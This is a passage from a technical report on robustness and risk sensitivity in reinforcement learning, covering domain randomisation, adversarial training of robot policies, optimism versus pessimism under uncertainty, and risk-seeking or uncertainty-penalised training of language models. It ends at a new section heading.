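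### When the agent's own model is the simulator

Some agents practise inside a world model, a model of their environment that they learn from data. The model is least reliable where the agent has little data. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls the exploitation of model errors the central risk of these models. It recommends judging them by whether they rank policies correctly, as well as by how realistic their predictions look.

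In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy for picking up a box with a humanoid robot exploited an error in the learned model. When the hand moved into a lifting pose, the simulated box jumped into its grasp. The researchers ran the policy on the real robot, where it failed, and retrained the model on recordings of the failure. The retrained model no longer made the error. This method uses the optimiser to find model errors, but it requires running a policy that relies on false physics on a real machine, which is acceptable for lifting a box but less so for driving a car.

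Exploitation does not always occur. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for an agent that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. The two stayed close on a task of swinging up a two-link arm, with three training runs and ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and to replanning, which it says corrected errors before they could build up. This explanation fits the theoretical result, but one simulated task is weak evidence. The paper adds that an agent can reduce exploitation further by using several models and accounting for their disagreement.

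### Averaging over many simulators

Domain randomisation replaces the single simulator with a large family of them. Before each practice run, the program draws new physical properties ξ, such as friction and mass, from a distribution $p$ that the designer has chosen. Training maximises the average return $J$ of the policy π, which *Physical AI* (2026) writes as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi;\xi)\right]$$

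When a policy is trained across many varied simulations, a trick that works in only one of them adds little to its average performance. For a four-legged robot, *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) varies friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times its usual value, adds loads of up to 5 kilograms, and includes sudden pushes and delays of up to 15 milliseconds. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), the method became popular after Sadeghi and Levine applied it to real-world navigation in 2017. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes a robotic hand trained by varying the size, mass and friction of the objects it handled.

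Domain randomisation maximises expected utility under a prior over models. It assumes an indifferent environment (β = 0), because the simulators do not react to the policy.

The next table compares what this assumption and two more pessimistic ones imply for a robot with three gaits. The entries are the metres the robot travels before it falls or time runs out. The designer gives the normal floor a probability of 85%, the slippery floor 14% and ice 1%.

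| Gait | Normal floor | Slippery floor | Ice | Average | Average over the worst 10% | Worst floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8.78 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Trot | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6.79 | 5.40 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |

Averaging favours the sprint, but it can also produce a cautious robot if the designer widens the range of simulators. If the slippery floor has a probability of 49% and the normal one 50%, the trot averages 6.44 and the sprint 5.98. An observer might call the trotting robot risk-averse, but it is only maximising its average over a set of floors in which slippery ones are more likely.

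The robot can adapt its gait to the floor if it can work out which floor it is on. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) reports that policies trained under heavy randomisation performed inconsistently when the researchers removed either the record of past observations or the component that estimates hidden quantities from it.

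### Training on the worst simulators

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, proposed training on the simulators where the policy does badly. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw 240 simulators from the designer's distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each.
3. Keep the 24 runs with the lowest returns.
4. Update the policy on those runs alone.

This approximately maximises the average over the worst 10% (CVaR). It therefore assumes a partly adversarial environment, which can make bad simulators up to ten times as likely but cannot add new ones. In the table, an agent trained this way trots. If the algorithm keeps all 240 runs, it becomes domain randomisation.

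Rajeswaran and colleagues' objective ranks simulators by expected return, but their algorithm ranks individual runs. A run can be among the worst 24 because its simulator was difficult or because it had an unlucky start. The trained policy therefore hedges against some ordinary chance as well as uncertainty about the model.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah". Hoppers trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass changed even slightly. A hopper trained with masses drawn around 6 succeeded at almost every mass between 3 and 9, with almost no loss of performance at any one mass. Training only on bad runs from the start was unstable because the policy had few successful runs to learn from, so the researchers first trained it on average performance across all runs.

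EPOpt can also correct its distribution of simulators with data from the target environment. In one test, the target was far from the simulators that the initial distribution favoured. After five episodes in the target, the hopper could move forward for a whole episode without falling, and after eleven it had a good policy. Learning from scratch in the target took more than 20,000 episodes. But the target was a simulator of the same kind, so some setting of the mass and friction matched it exactly, which is never true of a real robot.

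### Training against an opponent

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of simulators with a second learner. This adversary pushes the robot at chosen points, such as the feet, and earns the negative of the robot's reward. If $x_t$ is the robot's action at time $t$ and $f_t$ the adversary's force, the two policies π and ν play

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,x_t,f_t)\right]$$

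The algorithm, usually called RARL, alternates between training the robot against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed robot. It assumes that the environment is fully adversarial, as if β were minus infinity, but that no push can exceed a force limit.

The limit on what the opponent can choose matters as much as the attitude toward risk. In the table, the robot shuffles when the opponent can choose any floor and trots when the opponent can make the floor slippery but not icy.

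Pinto and colleagues used robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) to train 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks, and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without an adversary. When tested without an adversary, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah, against 5,093 for the baseline, and 5,854 on a two-legged walker, against 5,418. It scored about 1% lower than the baseline on the hopper and on a swimming robot, and both methods reached the maximum of 1,000 on a pole-balancing task. RARL policies also performed better than the baseline when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, which the adversary had never altered directly.

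The adversary learned sensible attacks. It pushed the pole in the direction it was already tilting, and it lifted the hopper's foot to reduce friction when the hopper touched the ground.

### Results on real robots

The most direct comparison of randomisation with a learned adversary comes from Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They trained walking policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid with each method, allowing the same kinds of disturbance within the same limits, and then made the robot cross five types of terrain 20 times each. It succeeded at the following rates:

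| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

In total, the robot succeeded 64 times out of 100 when trained with randomisation and 90 times when trained with the adversary. In a second test, which required the robot to follow a 48-second dance, the policy trained with randomisation became unstable and stopped after 26 seconds, while the policy trained with the adversary finished. Training with the adversary also did not worsen performance in simulation without disturbances, where the error in walking speed was 0.195 metres per second, compared with 0.206 for randomisation.

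These gains are large, and the stairs result would be hard to get by luck. But the trials repeated only the walk, not the training, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The adversarial method also started from an already trained policy, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

Randomisation has also succeeded on hardware. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without it survived about equally often in simulation, but on the real bicycle those trained without it shook violently and fell at once. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied robot arms that act on camera images. Training without randomisation led to low success rates on real objects. Varying the background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position together gave the best results, and changing the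 background or camera position every frame instead of once per episode added roughly another 3 to 8%.

The losses show up mainly in speed. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) told a simulated four-legged robot to run at 4 metres per second, starting eight times with each policy:

| Controller | Speed without randomisation | Falls | Speed with randomisation | Falls |
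|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic | 3.87 | 2 of 8 | 2.86 | 0 of 8 |
| Direct | 3.86 | 1 of 8 | 3.78 | 0 of 8 |

The rhythmic controller, which builds its movements from periodic waves, lost 26% of its speed, and the direct one lost 2%. The speeds are medians over the runs in which the robot stayed upright, so they don't account for falls. Each row is also based on only one trained policy per setting. Still, the difference suggests that the speed lost to robustness depends on how well the controller can adapt. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) attributes the loss to the amount of randomness, which enlarges the space that training has to explore and pushes policies towards conservative movement. It proposes teaching the robot an ideal gait first and robustness afterwards.

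### Opponents that are too strong

Pinto and colleagues warned that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. If the robot falls over whatever it does, every action gets the same low reward, so it can't learn which actions are better. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulated walker in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. When the adversary was unrestricted, the walker spent much of its training barely moving, with its torso low, and got little experience of walking well.

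Adversarial training can also make the robot too defensive. When Zhang and colleagues used an adversary that attacked at every step, the robot performed worse in calm conditions than the policy trained with randomisation. They then penalised the adversary for each attack, so it attacked only when the robot was vulnerable, such as at the first step onto a staircase. This penalty plays the same role as the penalty on KL divergence in the earlier games. It has to be set with care, because performance rose as the penalty increased, then fell once the adversary hardly attacked at all.

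Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, reward the adversary for the damage it causes divided by the squared size of its pushes. The adversary therefore gains from doubling a push only if this more than quadruples the damage. On a double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every level of force, including one beyond the training range. It also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of masses, although the masses never changed during training. Its advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, which is an easier task.

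Wu and colleagues instead give the adversary an incentive to hold back when the robot is close to falling. Their method had the highest average score on all four simulated tasks, but the evidence is uneven, with only five training runs per method. When the task was to keep a hopper upright, it scored 190, with a standard deviation of 191.

### An opponent with bounded rationality

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) limit the adversary's rationality by having it follow a quantal response, so it does not always choose the most harmful force. In this report's notation, the adversary has a uniform prior over forces, and its β is minus one divided by the temperature they adjust. At β = 0 it chooses forces at random, and at β = −∞ it is the same as the adversary in RARL.

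Their algorithm, QARL, starts near β = 0. In each round it draws several temperatures, trains both sides at each, and then moves the distribution of temperatures as far towards full rationality as it can without the robot's estimated return dropping below a set threshold. By the end, the target temperature is about 0.001, or β = −1,000.

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 simulated tasks. In the next table, performance is the return against a new adversary that they trained to defeat the finished policy. Robustness is the return with no adversary when masses, friction and similar properties are changed. Both are relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that they trained without an adversary.

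| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noise added to the learning steps | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Strength raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Strength raised as the robot improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL (rationality raised as the robot improves) | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The last two rows use the same kind of schedule, but one limits the opponent's strength and the other limits its rationality. Limiting strength helped much less. This may be because a less rational opponent pushes the robot hard from many directions, while a more rational one keeps attacking the same weak spot. In a maze with a side wind, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and withstood winds four times as strong as those in training, while the RARL robot learned a poor policy.

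Wu and colleagues later reran both methods on four tasks, and QARL's advantage mostly disappeared. QARL scored 293 to RARL's 268 on a running cheetah, but 254 to 258 on a running walker and 145 to 153 on the hopper. These differences are all smaller than the variation between training runs. The gain from a bounded opponent may therefore depend on the task and on how hard the opponent can push.

In QARL, a moderate β is only a stage of training that makes a difficult game easier to learn. The final opponent is almost perfectly rational, so, unlike in the friend-and-foe game, a moderate β does not describe the environment's attitude. Automatic domain randomisation, which *Physical AI* describes, follows a similar schedule without an opponent, widening each parameter's range once the policy copes with the current one. *HORIZON* (2026) also retries or reverses a widening if the robot can no longer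 recover.

### Disturbances that do not match the real errors

RARL assumes that any modelling error amounts to an extra force. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force at the foot against the direction of motion. This assumption describes only some errors well. A delayed or biased sensor changes what the robot perceives without acting on its body. A weak battery reduces the torque in the joints, and an adversary that can only push the torso and feet may be unable to imitate this. Zhang and colleagues covered more of these cases by letting their adversary distort the robot's observations, commands and joint torques.

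Protection against one error can even increase exposure to another. The shuffling gait in the earlier table is the safest on ice because the feet hardly leave the ground, but for the same reason they would catch on a cable that a sprinting robot steps over. A robot can also adapt too closely to the adversary it trains against. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a variant in which the adversary sometimes plays an average of its past strategies, so the robot cannot specialise against the latest one.

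Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper policy in simulators that all used the same torso mass and varied only in friction, damping and inertia, then tested it with other masses. The hopper still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training, so robustness does extend to some errors that training left out. But the researchers chose the omitted error, and their simulator could represent it. The same is true of the mass and friction tests of RARL, QARL and Lee and Lee's method. A good score on changed masses is little evidence that a policy can cope with a loose joint.

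According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the performance lost in moving from simulation to reality under domain randomisation assume a finite set of actions, so they do not cover most robots, which control their motors continuously.

A hardware trial covers more than a simulated one because it includes every error present in that robot on that day, even those nobody has thought of. However, if a robot crosses the same stairs 20 times without falling, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 20 crossings also give no bound on the failure rate of the same robot with worn joints or a cold battery.

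## When to assume help, when to assume harm, and how strongly

The designers of these robots did not trust the simulated physics, so they prepared the robots for harm. Many learning algorithms do the opposite and assign a higher value to an option the less data they have on it. Ortega and Legg gave no reason for such optimism, but learning provides one. An agent that overestimates an option soon corrects the mistake if it can keep trying, whereas one that underestimates the option avoids it and so doesn't collect the data that would correct the estimate. But an agent cannot correct an overestimate in time if it must act on fixed data or if one error can prevent any further attempts.

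### One familiar option and one unfamiliar one

Suppose each trial of an option pays either 1 or 0. Option A has paid 1 in 240 trials out of 400, an average of 0.60, and option B has paid 1 in 2 trials out of 4, an average of 0.50. If we allow an error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials, A's true average lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and B's could be anything from 0 to 1. An upper confidence rule picks the option with the highest upper limit, which is B. A lower confidence rule picks the option with the highest lower limit, which is A.

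The next table gives each rule's loss over 1,000 rounds compared with always picking the better option, assuming payoffs arrive at their average rate.

| Rule | Feedback | B truly averages 0.2 | B truly averages 0.5 | B truly averages 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | After every round | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Lower limit | After every round | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Upper limit | None | 400 | 100 | 0 |
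| Lower limit | None | 0 | 0 | 200 |

With feedback, the optimist never loses more than about 6, because B's upper limit falls as trials accumulate. The pessimist never tries B, so feedback doesn't help it. Without feedback, the optimist can lose 400 and the pessimist at most 200, although the pessimist still does worse if B is the better option.

Feedback also loses its value if errors are irreversible. When B averages 0.5, the optimist tries it 58 times before giving it up for the rest of the 1,000 rounds. If each trial had a 1% chance of destroying the machine, the chance of losing it during those trials would be 44%.

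### Optimism when the agent can try again

Regret is the total reward an agent loses while it learns, compared with following the best policy from the start. Optimism keeps regret low because each option the agent picks is either good, so the agent loses nothing, or unfamiliar, so the agent learns something. According to *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), almost all reinforcement learning algorithms with polynomial bounds on the data they need explore optimistically.

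*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm whose regret matches the theoretical minimum for any number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms matched it only after a long initial period. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the regret grows as

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}$$

once $K$ is large enough for this to be less than the total reward available. Four times as many episodes therefore only double the total regret, and the average regret per episode halves. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the formula gives about 2.2 per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.22 over a million, out of a possible 10. These guarantees assume that every episode begins afresh, so a mistake in one episode cannot spoil the next.

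Optimism can also come directly from the exponential formula. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) gives the agent a utility function that makes it seek risk only where the risk comes from its ignorance of the environment. In this report's notation, the agent tilts over models with a positive β and chooses its actions with α equal to β. In practice, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to each reward and then plans as usual. Its regret, averaged over its prior, grows with the square root of the number of steps. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) describes how the bonus spreads from later states to earlier ones, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones.

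This argument supports only optimism about models, because an agent that tilts over outcomes stays just as optimistic however much data it gathers.

### Pessimism when the data are fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from existing records, such as patients' treatments or recordings of human drivers, and cannot run experiments. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that an option with few records can look best by luck. This is the optimizer's curse in a setting where some options' estimated values are noisier than others.

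Suppose nine options are worth 0 and have 100 records each, while a tenth is worth −0.5 and has one record. If each record has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, an agent that picks the option with the highest average chooses the tenth 26% of the time. If it first subtracts $2/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the option's number of records, it chooses the tenth less than 1% of the time.

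A short proof explains why this works. Let $\hat\mu(x)$ be the estimated value of option $x$, and suppose every estimate is within $\Gamma(x)$ of the true value $\mu(x)$. Let $x^*$ be the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest lower limit. Then

$$\mu(\hat x)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(\hat x)-\Gamma(\hat x)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(x^*)-\Gamma(x^*)\ \ge\ \mu(x^*)-2\Gamma(x^*)$$

The agent loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best option, however little it knows about the others. In the example with A and B, the loss per round is at most 0.10 if A is best, but the bound is 1 if B is best, which gives no protection.

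Jin and colleagues extend this to many steps. Their algorithm plans backwards from the last step and subtracts Γ from the value of each action, whereas optimistic agents add it as a bonus. The loss is then at most twice the sum of Γ along the path that the best policy would take. This bound requires only that the data come from the environment in question and that Γ be large enough to cover the errors. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

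### Pessimism is not the only defensible rule

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies the simplest case, where an agent picks one option from fixed data. It compares rules that add $c/\sqrt{n}$ to each option's average, where $n$ is the number of records for that option and $c$ may be positive, zero or negative. For every $c$ within a wide range on either side of zero, the worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. The worst case depends mainly on the option with the fewest records, and those records are too few to determine its value, whichever rule the agent uses.

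They also proved that any rule that does very well on one problem does far worse than some other reasonable rule on another. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when the data was concentrated on the best or tenth-best option, and optimism did best when the data covered the poor options well but had little on the good ones.

This agrees with Jin and colleagues' theorem, which gives a strong guarantee only if the data cover the best policy well. Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism with a similar standard. They divide the agent's loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, and only the pessimistic rule always keeps this ratio within a logarithmic factor of a constant. Dividing by difficulty makes losses count for less when the best option has few records, which is where pessimism does badly.

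That seems reasonable when the records come from competent people. Doctors mostly prescribe treatments that work, so the treatments with many records tend to be good ones. Pessimism also has an advantage in numbers. Suppose $m$ randomly chosen options out of $k$ have plenty of data. Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimism has a better upper bound on its loss than optimism with a probability of at least

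$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

This is 50% when one of two options is well tried, and 99.6% when five of ten are. With ten options, optimism has the advantage only if the data cover all the bad options and none of the good ones.

### When an error is irreversible

Exploration is more dangerous when some errors are permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents that eventually do as well as the best policy in every environment they consider possible. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless near-maximal rewards are guaranteed forever, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

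*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that gives up this kind of exploration. The agent adds models of the world to a set, starting with those it currently considers most probable, until the set covers a fraction $q$ of its belief, say 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst model in the set. The imagined adversary can choose any model in the set without a penalty, as if β were minus infinity.

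On its own, such an agent could avoid a good option forever, like the pessimist that never tries B. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples models of the world and the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action and the agent learns from the result. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help approaches zero.

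The safety guarantee covers any event $E$ that has never happened, even one that the designers cannot describe. Consider a model that agrees with the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before $E$ cannot tell these two models apart, so the pessimistic one keeps its probability relative to the truth. As long as it stays among the models that the agent keeps, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. If $w_E$ is this model's prior probability, the chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

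$$1-\frac{1-q}{w_E}$$

The bound requires extreme pessimism. If $w_E$ is one in a million and we want a 99% guarantee, the agent has to consider models that cover 99.999999% of its belief. If the models cover only 95%, the bound guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, because this can make the true model much more probable and so raise $w_E$.

The guarantee also requires that the true environment is one of the agent's models, so it fails if the model class is misspecified. The theorem does not cover the mentor's actions, so the mentor must be trustworthy. The computation is intractable for any rich class of models, and the performance results hold only in the limit. The agent is as wary of unprecedented good events as of catastrophes. It does more than imitate the mentor, though. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with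 a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to favour the first.

### Only doubts that the data allow

An agent can try to infer β from how a reactive environment responds, but an indifferent environment has no true β to find, so somebody has to choose one. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use detection-error probabilities to keep the choice within plausible limits. The agent should guard only against models that its data could not easily reject.

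Suppose a machine earns 1 per day on average according to the reference model, with normal noise and a standard deviation of 1. At β = −0.2, the imagined adversary lowers the average to 0.8. Given 100 days of data, a statistician picks whichever of the two models fits better, which means comparing the sample average with the midpoint, 0.9. The sample average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so under either model the midpoint is one standard deviation from the expected value. The statistician is wrong 16% of the time. In general, with $N$ observations and noise σ, the probability of error is

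$$\Phi\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}|\beta|\,\sigma\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| β | Worst-case average | Error with 25 days | Error with 100 days | Error with 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| −1 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.00003% | almost 0 |

If we ignore models with an error probability below 10%, the most cautious β consistent with 100 days of data is −0.26. An agent with β = −1 would be guarding against a machine that earns nothing on average, which the data would almost certainly have ruled out. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* gives a simple exact method for computing these error probabilities in several standard models of household consumption with normal errors.

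The test can limit even the exponential formula's most extreme valuation. At β = −0.1, the formula valued the earlier gamble, with its one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000, at −862 because the adversary made the loss almost certain. A hundred observations would easily reject that model. With that many observations, the 10% threshold allows a chance of loss of up to 1.6%, so the worst expected loss is 16.

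In economics, the test has changed how people interpret caution. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* explains Barillas, Hansen and Sargent's 2009 result that modest doubt about the model can replace very large risk aversion in explaining choices and asset prices. The difference matters for policy because investors who dislike fluctuations they understand well would benefit from a steadier economy, while investors who doubt their model of growth would benefit from having less reason to doubt it.

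Detection-error probabilities limit the size of β but not its sign. A machine that earns 1.2 per day is exactly as hard to tell from the reference model as one that earns 0.8. The 10% threshold is also a convention, and a test on past data offers no protection if the environment changes later.

### Calibration and the effect of more data

A more practical method is to try several values of β and test the resulting policies on cases that weren't used to choose them. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) shows that the average alone is a poor guide. A little robustness reduces the variance roughly in proportion to the amount added, while the average changes much less. If one step away from neutrality reduces the variance by 10 and the average by 1, half a step might reduce the variance by 5 and the average by only 0.25.

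The paper therefore recommends plotting the average against the variance for each level of robustness and choosing a point on the curve. It estimates the curve from limited data by evaluating the robust decisions on many resampled datasets and averaging the results. The choice still depends on how much the decision-maker dislikes variance. The source of the held-out cases also matters, because cases from the training simulators share those simulators' omissions.

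How $\beta$ should change as data accumulate depends on what the agent tilts. An agent that tilts over outcomes has to reduce $|\beta|$ deliberately. At a fixed detection-error probability, $|\beta|$ falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With the 10% threshold, it is 0.51 after 25 days, 0.26 after 100 and 0.13 after 400.

For an agent that tilts over models, the adjustment shrinks with experience, as the effect of β did in the grid world. If the agent's belief about an option's average is normal with variance $\sigma^2/n$, the adjustment is $\beta\sigma^2/2n$. With a fixed β, this shrinks faster than the adjustment in a confidence rule, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Matching a confidence rule would require β to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the agent's total optimism or pessimism would still decline.

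### Language models trained to take risks

Several recent methods train language models with a positive β so that they search more widely. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, observe that standard training often makes a model better at the solutions it already produces frequently and less likely to find others. They replace the average reward with the certainty equivalent of the reward over the model's own answers. The uncertainty here comes from limited search, because the model has hardly tried some answers. The reward is not in doubt, since a program checks each answer to their mathematics problems.

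The change gives more weight to hard problems. In standard training, a problem the model solves once in 16 attempts has the same total weight as one it fails once in 16. At β = 2, the hard problem has five times the weight of the easy one.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea on a bandit with 100 arms, where the policy started close to an arm worth 0.6 and the best arm was worth 1. Policies with β below 4 stayed at 0.6, while those with β of 4 or more found the best arm. But a very large β slowed learning.

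They then trained five language models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The next table gives averages for three of the models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of problems solved with one attempt, and the second is the percentage solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model | Before training | Standard training | Risk-seeking training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
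| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The gains with 32 attempts are fairly consistent. Those with one attempt are less certain, because five of the six test sets have only 30 or 40 problems. A rival method that directly rewards success over several attempts scored 51.0 with 32 attempts on the 7B model, but 26.2 with one. Two of the five models did worse after risk-seeking training than before it when given very many attempts.

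Whether risk-seeking is the right objective depends on how people will use the model. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) considers systems that draw $N$ responses and return the one with the highest score. A model whose responses always score 0.6 has a higher average than one whose responses score 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. But with 16 draws, the best response from the second model scores 0.97 on average, while the best from the first still scores 0.6.

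### Searching for one exceptional solution

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to scientific and engineering problems where one excellent solution is enough. Its method, TTT-Discover, continues to train an open 120-billion-parameter model on the one problem it is trying to solve, at a cost of about $500 per problem. The model generates 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, usually starting from good earlier solutions.

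A fixed β worked poorly across tasks, so the method sets β with a KL budget. For each group of 64 attempts from the same starting point, it raises β until the tilted distribution is $\ln 2$ nats from equal weights, the same distance as spreading all the weight evenly over half the attempts. If one attempt has a reward of 1 and the other 63 have 0, β is 3.4 and the successful attempt gets 31% of the weight. If its reward is 10, β is 0.34 and the weight is still 31%. The budget therefore keeps the weights from depending on the reward scale and stops one lucky attempt from dominating the update.

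Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared several versions on a task of writing fast code for a graphics processor. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, β set by the budget | Yes | 1,203 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
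| Risk-seeking, β set by the budget | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |

Risk-seeking made a large difference only when combined with reusing earlier solutions, and the reuse mattered more. The researchers say further tuning might improve the weaker versions.

TTT-Discover tilts over rewards regardless of why they vary. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, add a bonus for ignorance alone. They train five variants of an 8-billion-parameter model and measure how much the variants disagree about each next token. The disagreement is zero if two variants both give even odds to the same two tokens, and 1 bit if each is certain of a different token. The bonus therefore works like the upper confidence rule and does not reward known randomness.

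Without a further term to keep them apart, the variants became almost identical within two or three rounds of training, and the bonus vanished. With this term, the method's best solution beat TTT-Discover's on three of four mathematical tasks. The method also kept a wider range of solution types, with an average entropy of 1.42 bits against 0.65. The runs lasted only six rounds of 64 attempts, so they provide little evidence about long searches.

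### Language models trained to distrust their rewards

A timer measures how fast a program runs, so an unusually fast program is a real success. Searching for outliers becomes dangerous when a learned reward model does the scoring, because an unusually high score may be a mistake. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that standard training on human preferences lacks pessimism, because it maximises the estimated reward as if the estimate were perfect. Standard training favours a response with a slightly higher estimated reward than another, even when that estimate is far more uncertain.

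A common remedy is to train several reward models and penalise responses on which they disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalises uncertainty while training the policy, and estimates it either from this disagreement or by asking a language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when the system selects a response, using a lower confidence rule. The system draws $N$ responses, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each score and returns the response with the highest result.

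*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and derives an effective reward from it. One of its two derivations uses a worst case with a KL penalty. By the identity behind the imagined adversary, this worst case equals the certainty equivalent with a negative β. Common rules for combining several reward models, such as taking the average or the lowest score, differ only in β.

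Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and another response scores of 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

| β | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.10 | 8.14 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.60 |
| −0.5 | 5.90 | 3.92 |
| −∞ | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The second response has the higher average reward, but moderate pessimism favours the first. The paper also takes a Bayesian approach, which averages over the uncertain reward. If the likelihood that a response is good rises exponentially with its reward, as in the Bayesian interpretation of KL penalties, this approach gives a positive β and favours the second response more strongly than the plain average does. The same distribution over rewards can therefore support either optimism or pessimism, and the choice between them cannot be settled by the mathematics alone.

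How well this kind of pessimism works also depends on how the reward models were trained. If all five learned from the same flawed judgements, they may all overrate the same response, and their agreement would make the wrong rating look reliable.

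## Whether ignorance justifies departing from expected utility

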